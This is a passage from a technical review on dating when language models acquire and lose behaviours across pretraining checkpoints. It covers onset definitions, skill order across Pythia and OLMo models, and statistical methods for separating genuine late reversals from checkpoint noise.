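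For a study of late reversals, the best default seems to be to date a behaviour from when its score crosses a fixed threshold and stays above it for a sustained period. A fall late in training does not change that date, but it can shift the midpoint of a curve fitted to the whole run.

### How closely checkpoints fix the date

Whichever definition is used, checkpoints only show that the onset came between the first checkpoint where the score is above the threshold and the one before it. In Pythia, an onset first seen at step 2,000 could have come at any point after step 1,000, a period in which the total amount of training doubled, while an onset first seen at step 101,000 is dated to within 1%. Even these intervals assume that the score didn't cross the threshold and fall back between two earlier checkpoints.

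The uncertainty is larger for the gap between two onsets. If checkpoints are s steps apart and behaviour B first appears L steps after behaviour A, then

L − s < true gap < L + s

Two behaviours that appear at neighbouring Pythia checkpoints may be almost simultaneous or almost 2,000 steps apart. If they appear at the same checkpoint, the data don't show which came first.

Sometimes only one end of the interval in which a behaviour was learned is known. If the behaviour is already present at the first checkpoint, that checkpoint is the latest possible date, but there is no useful earliest one. If the behaviour never appears, the earliest possible date is the end of the run, and there is no latest one. A researcher who ranks behaviours by when they were learned has to decide where to place these cases, and that decision can affect the result.

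### The order in which skills appear

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, asked whether different models learn skills in the same order. They describe 91 tasks, of which 53 are simple and 38 chain simple ones together. For example, turning "run" into "running" is a simple task, and turning it into "RUNNING" adds a second operation. They scored models from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families, with between 410 million and 13 billion weights, at about 20 checkpoints each. The checkpoints came from the first trillion tokens of training, or from the whole run for Pythia.

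Copying a string and resolving simple pronouns came first. Changing between upper and lower case followed, then plurals and "-ing" forms, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translating a word. Multi-step arithmetic and the harder reasoning tasks came last, if at all. In 54 of 76 cases, a task that chained two others appeared no earlier than either of them. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in 3 cases it appeared before both. Those 3 all involved picking out the first letter of a word.

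They ranked the tasks by onset in each model and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They repeated this with several definitions of onset.

| Criterion for onset | Model pairs | Mean correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first reaches 80% | 45 | 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.93 |
| Accuracy first reaches 50% | 36 | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
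| Accuracy stays at 80% for three checkpoints | 36 | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best accuracy | 36 | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best accuracy | 36 | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

The first row, which gives the headline figure of 0.81, covers ten models, while the other rows leave out Pythia-2.8B. Over the same 36 pairs as the other rows, the first row's mean correlation is 0.82. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% therefore lowers the mean from 0.86 to 0.82, and requiring the score to stay there lowers it to 0.79. Switching to a relative definition has a much larger effect. For instance, the correlation between Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2-13B is 0.72 with the fixed 50% threshold and 0.09 with a threshold of half the best score.

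Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds do badly because a weak model can reach a large fraction of its own low best score early, without being able to do the task. That is probably part of the reason. Another part may be that Liu and colleagues rank all the tasks a model never learns joint last. Two models that fail at the same tasks then automatically agree about them, which raises the correlation for fixed thresholds. Relative thresholds give most of these tasks a date, which removes much of that agreement. Calculating the correlation only over tasks that both models learn would show how much of the 0.8 comes from a shared order of learning and how much from shared failures.

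The order is also coarse early in training. Liu and colleagues say their checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, or about 9,500 Pythia steps. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B could copy a made-up word by about step 2,000. Several early skills could therefore appear between two consecutive checkpoints, in any order, and receive the same date. The evidence supports a shared order for broad groups of skills much better than for neighbouring tasks within a group.

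### From copying to composition

Yang and colleagues dated a longer series of events within one behaviour. Each of their prompts invents a small system of word endings, shows some examples and asks for a form that it hasn't shown. Here is a shortened prompt of the same kind:

```
small tep = tep-il
big rond = rond-or
one lim = lim-um
many sask = sask-nak
small one gree = gree-il-um
small many doff = doff-il-nak
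big one brip = brip-or-um
big many plash =
```

The correct answer is "plash-or-nak", which combines the endings for "big" and "many". A model that copies the closest example, "big one", would answer "plash-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model can't have memorised the answer.

Besides scoring the answers, they measured which part of the prompt the model relied on. They blocked attention from the answer position to one piece of the prompt and recorded how far the margin m between the correct and the copied form moved. They did this once for the copied ending ("-um" in the example) and once for the requested value ("many"), and compared the sizes of the two changes:

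D = average of ( |change in m, copied ending blocked| − |change in m, requested value blocked| )

When D is positive, the closest example has more influence on the answer. When it turns negative, the requested value has taken control.

OLMo-2-7B reached the stages of the task in this order:

| What the model does | Criterion | Tokens of training |
|---|---|---|
| Begins its answer with the new word | over 85% of prompts | 11 billion |
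| Gives the right ending for the first attribute alone | 70% | 76 billion |
| Writes a combination that the prompt has shown | 50% | 224 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the second attribute alone | 70% | 338 billion |
| Relies more on the requested value than on the copied ending | D below zero | 336 to 630 billion |
| Ranks the correct form first among four | over 25%, the chance level | 1,464 billion |
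| Writes the correct form with no options supplied | 15% | 3,586 billion |

The fifth row gives the date as an interval between two checkpoints. The other dates are the points at which a curve fitted against the logarithm of tokens crosses the threshold. Yang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of these dates by refitting the curve to 300 random resamples of the prompts. For the choice among four forms, the resulting range was 1,270 to 1,675 billion tokens. But a fresh set of prompts from the same generator gave a date of 1,790 billion, so the range appears too narrow.

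The criteria also differ from row to row, which makes the gaps between dates hard to interpret. The threshold for free generation is low, at 15%. OLMo-2-7B wrote the correct form on only 17% of prompts at the end of its main pretraining stage, after 3.9 trillion tokens. If the threshold were 50%, as it is for combinations already shown, free generation would have no onset in that stage.

Control seems to change about a trillion tokens before behaviour, but only if behaviour means choosing among four forms. If it means preferring the correct form to the copied one, both changes first appear at the same checkpoint, 630 billion tokens. Two other runs give stronger evidence that control changes first. In OLMo-3-7B, D was negative by 600 billion tokens and the preference had changed by 1.3 trillion. In Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, the same changes had appeared by 545 and 818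 billion tokens, respectively.

By the end of training, ten of the 17 runs had still not ranked the correct form first more often than chance. These include all five Pythia runs, from 1.4 billion to 12 billion weights, in which the closest example determined the answer throughout. Pythia's training stops at 300 billion tokens, before the point at which OLMo-2-7B switched, so the Pythia models may not have trained for long enough. More text isn't always sufficient, however, since OLMoE also failed after 5 trillion tokens.

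In some of the successful runs, control changed more than once. OLMo-2-13B switched to the requested value between 168 and 336 billion tokens, was again controlled by the closest example at 630 billion, and had switched back to the requested value by 839 billion. In OLMo-7B-0424, an older model, D first turned negative at 838 billion tokens but hovered around zero until 2.3 trillion, while fitted accuracy passed chance at 1.6 trillion. Control therefore changed before accuracy passed chance if the change is dated by D's first crossing of zero, but afterwards if the crossing has to last.

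Fitted and observed dates can also be far apart. SmolLM3-3B first ranked the correct form top on more than a quarter of prompts at 4.1 trillion tokens, but the curve fitted to its scores doesn't cross that level until 7.6 trillion.

Two further experiments limit how far the order generalises. When the task used short codes instead of made-up words, OLMo-2-7B could write unseen combinations by 131 billion tokens and passed chance at 143 billion, but it did not reach the threshold for combinations it had been shown until 815 billion, so the parts did not come before the whole. Yang and colleagues also trained Pythia-1.4B directly on the task. They had predicted that control would change at least 250 steps before accuracy rose, but both changes were complete by the first check at step 250. When they repeated the runs with a check every 10 steps, accuracy passed chance at step 10 or 20 and control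 changed at step 20. Some models therefore follow the sequence in the table during pretraining on the made-up-word version of the task, but other training can produce the same ability in a different order.

### What the first right answers may consist of

A model may get its first answers right by favouring common words and familiar phrases, without having learned the rule being tested. Michaelov and colleagues compared models with n-gram predictors, which estimate a word's probability from how often it follows the previous n − 1 words in the training text. When n = 1, the predictor uses only the word's overall frequency. They calculated these probabilities, with n from 1 to 5, for words in sentences that don't occur in the training text, and correlated them with each model's log-probabilities for the same words at every checkpoint.

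The correlation with word frequency peaked first, then the correlation with two-word sequences, and so on up to five-word sequences. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, especially in larger models. The same pattern appeared in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion weights, in the GPT-2 models and in the two non-transformer designs. From step 80 onward, the log-probabilities of the three Parc architectures correlated with each other at 0.93 or more.

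This plausibly explains the early dip in the cabinet example. A model that relies on word frequency would favour "is", the more common verb, and one that relies on two-word sequences would favour it because "cabinet" is singular. The word "keys" can affect the choice once the model uses five-word sequences, because "keys to the cabinet are" is five words long. All of these strategies give the right answer on the agreement item "The key to the cabinet", so only conflict items can show when the model learned the rule.

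A word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to its context together account for up to 98% of the variance in the models' word probabilities. That figure covers a broad sample of words, from very common to rare, and the choice between two common verbs may contribute little to it. A model could therefore learn or lose agreement without changing the figure much. The relationship is also a correlation, so it doesn't show that a model computes its predictions by counting sequences.

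A behaviour's onset can also come earlier when the test sentences contain phrases from the training text. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) counted a BLiMP sentence pair as seen if either sentence's key phrase occurred word for word in the training text, and as unseen otherwise. For the pair "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", the key phrases are "this sketch" and "this sketches". They trained small models for 2,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and recorded when accuracy first reached 80% on the seen pairs and on the unseen pairs.

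| Grammatical test | Steps by which seen pairs led, 60-million-weight model | Runs with a significant lead |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 | 100 to 500 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 | 300 to 500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 | 300 to 900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500 to 600 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is" constructions | 400 to 500 | 3 of 3 |

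The checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so each of these leads is uncertain by up to 100 steps in either direction. To test for significance, Muckatira and colleagues divided the pairs at random 1,000 times, keeping the two groups the same size, and checked how often a random division produced as large a lead. They found a lead in five of the six tests, and dropped the other, the second determiner test, from their main analysis because it showed none.

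The leads fit the idea that a model first handles phrases seen in training and only later applies the rule to new ones, but they don't prove it. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words than phrases that don't, and random division controls for group size but not for word frequency. A pair also counted as seen if its phrase appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had begun to answer correctly. A stricter test would match the two groups for word frequency and count a phrase as seen only if it had appeared by the checkpoint being tested.

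Researchers could take the same precaution with Pythia by separating prompts that contain familiar phrases from the rest and dating the onset of the behaviour for each group. To find those phrases, they could count word sequences in the Pile, Pythia's training data, as Michaelov and colleagues did with a search tool called infini-gram.

### Steps in single tokens beneath a smooth average

The average training loss is little help in dating when a behaviour is learned, because it falls smoothly while individual predictions improve at very different times. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and, throughout training, recorded its loss on each token of a fixed validation text. The loss on a typical token stayed roughly level, dropped over a fairly short stretch of training and then levelled off. In the examples they compared across three independent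 runs, the loss on a given token dropped at about the same time in each run. They also allowed for rising losses, since some tokens become harder for the model to predict during training.

The average loss hides these steps because each token contributes so little to it. In a validation text of 10,000 tokens, a sudden drop of 2 in the loss on one token lowers the average by only 0.0002. Many such drops, spread over the run, add up to a smooth curve. Wang and colleagues found that the model learns many tokens early and progressively fewer later. They then replaced each token's drop with one shared shape, placed at that token's learning time. The sum of these shapes still closely matched the rate at which the overall loss fell, so the shape of the overall curve depends mainly on when the model learns each token.

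Fitting an S-curve gives every token a learning time, even if the token improves gradually, so the fitted times alone are not evidence that learning is abrupt. An intervention is a better check of whether the times are meaningful. Wang and colleagues used a smaller model to find training samples with many tokens learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training at step 2,000 with more of these samples and fewer of the samples with the smallest share of such tokens. Validation loss fell about 11% faster than with the original mixture.

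## Telling a real reversal from measurement noise

If a model answers a prompt correctly at step 60,000 and wrongly at step 100,000, its preference may have changed for good, or the two answers may be so nearly equal in probability that small changes in the weights keep changing which one is more likely. Comparing the best of 154 checkpoints with the last one will almost always show some drop, so a late reversal needs a definition that chance alone rarely satisfies.

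### Forgetting events

The simplest definition comes from image classification. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, recorded a forgetting event whenever a network classified a training example correctly at one step and wrongly at the next:

acc(i, t) = 1 and acc(i, t + 1) = 0, for example i at step t

"An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning" calls an example unforgettable if the network got it right at some point and never got it wrong again. Checking every example after every update would have taken too much computation, so the study checked each one only when it came up in a training batch. Its counts of how often the network forgot an example are therefore lower bounds.

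On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the examples were unforgettable in all five runs. On CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes, the figure was 31.3%. Networks trained with different seeds tended to forget the same photographs, and the correlation between two runs' forgetting counts was 0.89. When Toneva and colleagues gave a fifth of the photographs random labels, none of those examples was unforgettable. They also deleted the 30% of CIFAR-10 that networks forgot least and trained a new network that did about as well as one trained on the full set. Forgetting therefore depends a good deal on the example, not only on chance differences between runs.

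To estimate how much forgetting happens by chance, they applied the same updates, shuffled, to a copy of the network. The copy forgot each example at most twice. This control is weaker than it looks, because a network given shuffled updates probably gets few examples right, and so there are few it can forget.

A forgetting event is too weak a criterion for a late reversal, since one wrong answer in the middle of a long run of right ones would count. Language models produce many such events. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with between 150 million and 13 billion weights, trained on Japanese, English and source code. Many individual questions kept alternating between right and wrong long after the early part of training. Over the last 20% of checkpoints, they also calculated the average change in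 score from one checkpoint to the next:

average of |score(t + 1) − score(t)|

The changes were not consistently smaller in larger models. Nishida and colleagues did not look at the models' probabilities, so it's unclear how many flips were between answers with nearly equal probabilities.

### A rule for late reversals

A stricter rule uses three curves: accuracy and mean margin on the conflict items, and accuracy on the agreement items. In Pythia, the rule should start at step 1,000 because the checkpoints are evenly spaced from then on.

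```
smooth each curve over 3 neighbouring checkpoints

right stretch: 5 or more checkpoints in a row, conflict accuracy >= 0.8
wrong stretch: 5 or more checkpoints in a row, conflict accuracy <= 0.4

late reversal, if all of these hold:
    a wrong stretch follows a right stretch
    no further right stretch comes after it
    mean margin in right stretch - mean margin in wrong stretch >= 1
    agreement accuracy >= 0.8 throughout the wrong stretch
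```

The exact numbers are a matter of convention, but researchers should fix them before looking at any curves, as Li and Sreedhar did with their rule for classifying outcomes. Five Pythia checkpoints span 4,000 steps. For a single prompt, the sign of the margin can replace accuracy.

The margin condition excludes near-ties, where accuracy can drop sharply even though the model's probabilities have barely changed. A fall of 1 in the margin means the odds of the right answer against the wrong one have shrunk by a factor of about 2.7. In the invented cabinet run, the margin averages +0.89 over the three rows where "are" ranks first and −0.48 over the last two. This fall of 1.37 meets the condition.

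Three other shapes can look like a late reversal if a study has only a few checkpoints. The margins below are invented.

| Shape | Step 2,000 | Step 20,000 | Step 60,000 | Step 100,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early dip | −0.7 | +0.9 | +1.4 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Late reversal | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Slow decline | +0.9 | +1.7 | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Repeated switching | +0.7 | −0.6 | +0.8 | −0.7 | +0.6 |

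In an early dip, no stretch of right answers comes before the stretch of wrong ones. In a slow decline, the margin shrinks but there is no stretch of wrong answers, so the model still scores the right answer higher when training ends. In repeated switching, a stretch of wrong answers has stretches of right answers both before and after it.

The classification depends on when training stops. If training had ended at step 100,000, the model in the bottom row would have counted as a late reversal. The slow decline might have become a late reversal with another 100,000 steps.

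### How large a fall luck can produce

Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 0.60 at all 154 checkpoints, and that a tester scores each checkpoint on 100 fresh items. The standard error of each score is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.049

The highest of 154 independent scores lies, on average, about 2.66 standard errors above the true value:

0.60 + 2.66 × 0.049 ≈ 0.73

Any one checkpoint has about a 1 in 200 chance of scoring 0.73 or more, but the chance that at least one of the 154 does is about even. Nobody chose the last checkpoint for its score, so its expected score is 0.60. The tester would therefore see a fall from 0.73 to 0.60 in a model that hadn't changed.

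A standard significance test makes this worse because it doesn't account for the first checkpoint having been chosen for having the highest score. It puts the difference between 0.73 and 0.60 at about two standard errors, near the usual threshold. Testing more items reduces the problem. With 1,000 items per checkpoint, the best score would be about 0.64.

### Using the same items at every checkpoint

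A fixed test reuses the same items at every checkpoint, so the calculation above doesn't apply to it directly. If the 100 items happen to be easy, they raise the score at every checkpoint and can't create a difference between two checkpoints. If the weights stopped changing, all 154 scores would be identical.

The noise that remains comes from changes in the weights. Suppose the model always gets 45 of the items right and 25 wrong, while the other 30 are so close to a tie that each checkpoint amounts to a coin flip. Expected accuracy is still 0.60, but only 30 items vary, so the standard deviation is

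√(30 × 0.25) / 100 ≈ 0.027

and the best of 154 scores would be about 0.67. But if those 30 items come from three templates, and the ten items in each template always flip together, the standard deviation is

10 × √(3 × 0.25) / 100 ≈ 0.087

This is larger than the 0.049 for fresh items. At one checkpoint in eight, the model would get all three templates right and score 0.75. Reusing items therefore removes one source of noise but does not guarantee a steadier curve.

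Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so a model that changes its answer to an item tends to keep the new answer for the next few checkpoints. A chance rise or fall in the score can therefore last for several checkpoints, and five matching results in a row are weaker evidence of a real change than they would be if the checkpoints were independent.

When the items are the same, a comparison of two checkpoints should use only the items whose result changed. If *b* items go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, and the items change independently,

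z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

McNemar's test gives z = 2.5 for a fall from 73 right answers to 60 if the model lost 20 of them and gained 7 others, but only 1.6 if it lost 38 and gained 25. The test doesn't correct for having picked the best checkpoint, which has to be handled separately.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of noise on 30 benchmarks as the standard deviation of a model's score over its last *n* checkpoints, divided by the mean score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of models with a billion weights varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints. A fall of one point between two late checkpoints would therefore be unremarkable on that benchmark.

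They also trained 20 models of that size, ten with different starting weights and ten with the training data in different orders. Benchmarks with more noise between checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. Rescoring late checkpoints takes much less compute than training new models, so it's a good way to find unstable tests, but it can't show whether a particular reversal would happen again in another run.

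Five checkpoints gave a rough estimate of the noise for most benchmarks. With 20 checkpoints, the estimate was reliably within 20% of the value from all 30 for 34 of 39 benchmarks and benchmark averages. Because the 20 checkpoints came from the same 30, this comparison makes the 20-checkpoint estimate look more accurate than it is.

Heineman and colleagues found that continuous scores were much less noisy than right-or-wrong ones. They divided the spread of scores between models by the noise between checkpoints. On a set of mathematics problems, this ratio was 1.9 for exact-match scoring and 88.6 for the log-probability of the correct answer per byte of text. For detecting reversals, the margin between the correct answer and its strongest rival is a better measure than that log-probability, because a rival can overtake the correct answer even while the correct answer's probability rises.

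### Reducing the risk of a false reversal

Researchers can avoid being misled by a lucky peak if they choose the checkpoint on one set of items and measure the fall on another. In the example with fresh items, the chosen checkpoint would score 0.73 on the first set but about 0.60 on the second, and the apparent fall would disappear. The two sets should not share templates, or a chance effect on one template will appear in both. Splitting the items doesn't help if a checkpoint is briefly better on all prompts of the type, because both sets will show the same peak.

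Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints reduces such brief swings. With fresh items, a moving average over three checkpoints lowers the expected best score from 0.73 to about 0.67. Heineman and colleagues ranked partly trained models by a moving average of their scores, and at almost every training step this ranking agreed better with the final one than a ranking by single-checkpoint scores did.

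Nishida and colleagues also averaged the weights of up to 20 consecutive checkpoints and, separately, took a majority vote over the checkpoints' answers. Both methods made individual answers flip less often, and wider windows helped more. But a model with averaged weights never existed during training, so averaging the scores is safer for finding out when a behaviour changed. Any averaging makes the date of the change less precise. One very bad checkpoint can also pull down three averaged values in a row, so the stretches in the rule have to be longer than the smoothing window.

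Items from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so 200 prompts can carry much less information than their number suggests. If *n* prompts come in groups of *k* and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. For 200 prompts from ten templates, with ρ = 0.3, that is about 30. Li and Sreedhar calculate their confidence intervals by drawing prompts at random, with replacement, 1,000 times within each template. This shows how much the result might vary with other prompts from the same templates. To allow for different templates as well, a researcher has to draw whole templates at random.

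Searching many tasks, like searching many checkpoints, can turn up false reversals by chance. BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs give 402 curves across six Pythia models. If each curve had a 5% chance of showing a false reversal, a search would find about 20. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of curves, which gives 0.05 / 402 ≈ 0.00012. A thousand resamples are too few to estimate probabilities that small, so the correction requires tens of thousands. The correction is stricter than necessary when the tasks overlap, but a reversal that passes it is unlikely to have appeared only because so many curves were searched.

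More frequent checkpoints can show whether a fall was limited to a single checkpoint or lasted. For Pythia-1B, whose optimizer states are public, a researcher could resume training from just before the fall and save a checkpoint every 50 steps.

None of these remedies shows whether the reversal would recur if the model were trained again. To find out, the researcher has to repeat the run with one or more new seeds, and decide the number in advance. Li and Sreedhar had a rule against adding seeds after seeing a verdict, because someone who keeps adding runs until the result looks right will eventually succeed.

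### Which predictions fluctuate

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, looked for fluctuations in models' predictions on ordinary text. They trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights five times, changing the seed and the order of the training data each time. Each run took a million steps, about six passes through 5.1 billion tokens of English web text. At 222 checkpoints per run, they scored the same million tokens of held-out text, each with the preceding text as context.

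They scored each token by its surprisal, −log₂ p, which is the training loss measured in bits. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens gives about 15.6 bits, and lower is better. They fitted a smooth curve to each token's surprisal over training and calculated five measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Final surprisal | average over the last quarter of the run |
| Variability within a run | standard deviation over the last quarter of the run |
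| Age of acquisition | logarithm of the step at which the fitted curve is first halfway between chance and its lowest point |
| Forgettability | sum of all the rises along the fitted curve |
| Variability between runs | average squared distance between the fitted curves from different runs |

If a fitted curve goes from 15.6 bits down to 6, up to 9, down to 4 and up to 5, its forgettability is 3 + 1 = 4 bits.

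Many of the rises and falls recurred across training runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. The correlation between runs was 0.84 for age of acquisition, 0.79 for forgettability, and 0.65 for variability within a run. The five runs used different data orders, so a rise that appears in all of them can't be due to a particular batch. Chang and colleagues conclude that some changes depend on what the model has learned by that point.

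They then tried to predict each measure from simple properties of the text. The percentages are shares of the variation between tokens.

| Measure | Explained by the token's frequency | Added by its 5-gram probability | Explained by all six properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | 26.8% | 32.5% | 61.2% |
| Variability within a run | 24.8% | 5.0% | 31.5% |
| Age of acquisition | 76.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
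| Forgettability | 8.3% | 14.9% | 27.2% |
| Variability between runs | 19.5% | 4.2% | 28.1% |

The models learned frequent tokens earlier, predicted them more steadily and forgot them less. Tokens that often follow the preceding four in the training text were also more stable and less forgettable. The other four properties added little. The models predicted tokens better in longer contexts, but less steadily and with more forgetting. Variability and forgetting were lower in contexts made up of common words. Tokens that appear in varied surroundings were slightly less stable. Nouns were more forgettable than verbs, and single-token words were the least forgettable.

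These results matter for conflict items, where the correct continuation is by design uncommon after the nearest words. "Cabinet are" is rare, so its probability should fluctuate more than that of "cabinet is", even if the model's grammar doesn't change. A fair comparison would include ordinary tokens with similar frequency and 5-gram probability. If those fluctuate as much as the conflict items, there is little reason to think the model has lost a rule.

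A token can have high forgettability without a late reversal. Of the 269 tokens in both the top 5% for forgettability and the bottom 5% for final surprisal, 92% had a sudden rise in surprisal of more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. Chang and colleagues also point out that surprisal can rise without the model getting worse, because the actual next word may be an unlikely one.

Their checkpoints cover early training better than late training, because the gaps between them grow from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end. Only about a dozen checkpoints fall in the last quarter of the run. Variability within a run is therefore calculated from few values, which may be one reason it was the least consistent measure across seeds.

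### Ten runs at each of five sizes

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated Pythia's training with new random seeds. They trained nine new models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of 50 runs including the five originals. A new seed changes both the starting weights and how the training documents are shuffled and packed into sequences, so these runs can't separate the effects of the two.

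Average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was similar across seeds, but the individual answers were not. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds (κ) peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000. The suspected reason is that all the models were choosing the same wrong answers at that point. By step 10,000, κ had fallen to about 0.5, where it stayed. For questions with four options and evenly spread answers, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give different answers 37.5% of the time. The runs' overall scores are close despite this disagreement. One question that goes from right to wrong in one run is therefore poor evidence about what models of that size generally do.

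Van der Wal and colleagues found that checkpoints' agreement with the same run's final answers rose steadily after step 10,000. Some of that rise is inevitable, since later checkpoints are closer to the last one. They scored only every tenth checkpoint after step 3,000 to save computing time, so their results don't measure the noise between neighbouring checkpoints.

One late decline did recur across seeds. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell at every model size except 410 million parameters, and it fell most in the smallest models. The median over ten runs shows the fall, so one unlucky run can't explain it. Van der Wal and colleagues link it to earlier work on "saturation", in which a small model's hidden state has too few dimensions for the output probabilities it must produce, but they did not test this explanation. A researcher who finds a late reversal in a small Pythia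 model therefore has to rule out this general decline, which is another reason to require that the agreement items stay solved.

To find unusual runs, they compared each model's final accuracy with that of the other seeds of its size, on four tasks where every size did better than chance. Only two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, were more than two standard deviations from the mean. Both had sudden jumps in training loss, called loss spikes. A researcher who had only one of these runs could mistake the damage from a spike for a normal stage of learning, so it's worth checking the loss curve around any reversal.

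The weights of these two runs were unusual before their accuracy fell. Van der Wal and colleagues assigned every checkpoint to one of five states, using statistics such as the size and spread of its weights. The other runs passed through the states in order, but these two returned to earlier ones. The number of checkpoints in each state predicted final accuracy at this size with an R² of 0.99, which is less impressive given that there were only ten runs and two were outliers. The predictions were reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to be much use as a warning.

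Repeated runs put a limit on how rare a reversal can be. If it appears in all *n* runs, the lowest rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

0.05^(1/n)

If every run shows the reversal, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the share of all such runs that would show it is 37% for three runs and 74% for ten. The Pythia suite has no repeated runs for its five sizes above 410 million weights. The closest substitute is the second model of each size, trained on the deduplicated Pile, but if only one of the two models shows a reversal, the difference in training text could be the reason.

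## A rule learned early and then displaced by a more common pattern

Li and Sreedhar trained small models on text that they could edit, so they could test why a model loses a rule as well as when. One model, with 11.5 million weights, learned to use "she" after a girl's name and later stopped. Its accuracy on held-out conflict items such as "Sue cried because", which call for "she" over the more common "he", reached 0.94 by step 925 but was near zero by the end of the run (steps 3,500 to 4,400). The model still got agreement items such as "Tom cried because" right, and the training text still contained evidence for the rule. Li and Sreedhar call this kind of loss "natural ungrokking".

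### The experiment

The models were transformers with four layers and two attention heads per layer. Each run took 4,400 steps of 65,536 tokens, or about 288 million tokens. A Pythia model processes that many tokens in its first 138 steps, so the loss of the rule, though late in these short runs, would count as very early in Pythia's training.

Li and Sreedhar trained models on either TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by language models, or filtered web pages. They define a rule's support frequency as the number of times per token that the text shows the rule being followed. For the pronoun rule, this means "she" appearing within 16 tokens of a girl's name or another feminine cue, which happens 1.67 times per thousand tokens in TinyStories. They also varied the amount of distinct text, using 1.5 tokens per weight, 5 tokens per weight or the full text (about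 30 tokens per weight for TinyStories and 40 for the web pages). Models given the smaller amounts were trained on the same text many times. Three seeds for each combination of text and amount gave 18 runs.

A fixed classifier sorted the runs by their accuracy on held-out conflict items. It averaged each curve over three neighbouring checkpoints and took the mean of the last 10% of checkpoints as the final score. It then applied these conditions in order:

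| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Unstable | accuracy varies by 0.2 or more over the final stretch |
| Recovered | final score at least 0.8 |
| Displaced | reached 0.8 earlier, final score at most 0.6 |
| Partial | reached 0.8 earlier, final score between 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Never | never reached 0.8 |

Li and Sreedhar committed their measures, thresholds and predictions to version control before reading the relevant data. They published the record with their code, so others can check the order of events. Of 42 predictions, 22 were right and 12 were wrong. They could not score the other 8 because a validity check had failed.

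The pronoun rule survived in all nine TinyStories runs and in none of the nine web runs, regardless of the amount of text. But the classifier labelled only one of the web runs "displaced". Six were unstable and two never learned the rule. The unstable runs include all three on the full web text, which are the main examples of the collapse. The paper's table of interventions counts those three as displaced. Each of them got all 12 held-out items right at its best checkpoint, but at the end they got only 0, 2 and 2 right.

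The test is very small, with only 12 items, so accuracy on a single checkpoint can only change in steps of 0.083. The 0.94 must therefore be an average over several checkpoints. The rise and fall also appeared in Li and Sreedhar's larger test with new sentence frames, so the wording of the 12 items probably did not cause it.

Li and Sreedhar's companion study, *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, tested eight structural behaviours in models of the same size trained on text resembling TinyStories. Accuracy on three of them rose and then fell in all five seeds. It fell from 74% to 24% for ending sentences, from 87% to 66% for continuing after a modal verb, and from 89% to 64% for ordering adjectives. Losses of this kind therefore aren't limited to web text. Li and Sreedhar describe their result as hypothesis-generating.

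### How well support frequency explains the outcome

Li and Sreedhar argue that support frequency determines whether a rule survives. Comparing the two texts can't establish this, because the texts also differ in vocabulary, subject matter and style. The web runs also used lower learning rates and no weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). When Li and Sreedhar trained a model on TinyStories with the web settings, it ended at 0.927, so those settings alone don't destroy the rule.

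The measure of support was also flawed, because the counter chosen in advance recognised only single-token names and found no girls' names in the web vocabulary. The measure was supposed to predict which rules would be lost by comparing the evidence for each rule with the evidence for the competing pattern, but both predictions about the ranking failed. On the web text, it gave the pronoun rule a ratio of 6.94. Two rules that mostly survived, one for choosing "a" or "an" and one for verb forms after a negation, had lower ratios of 2.50 and 4.85.

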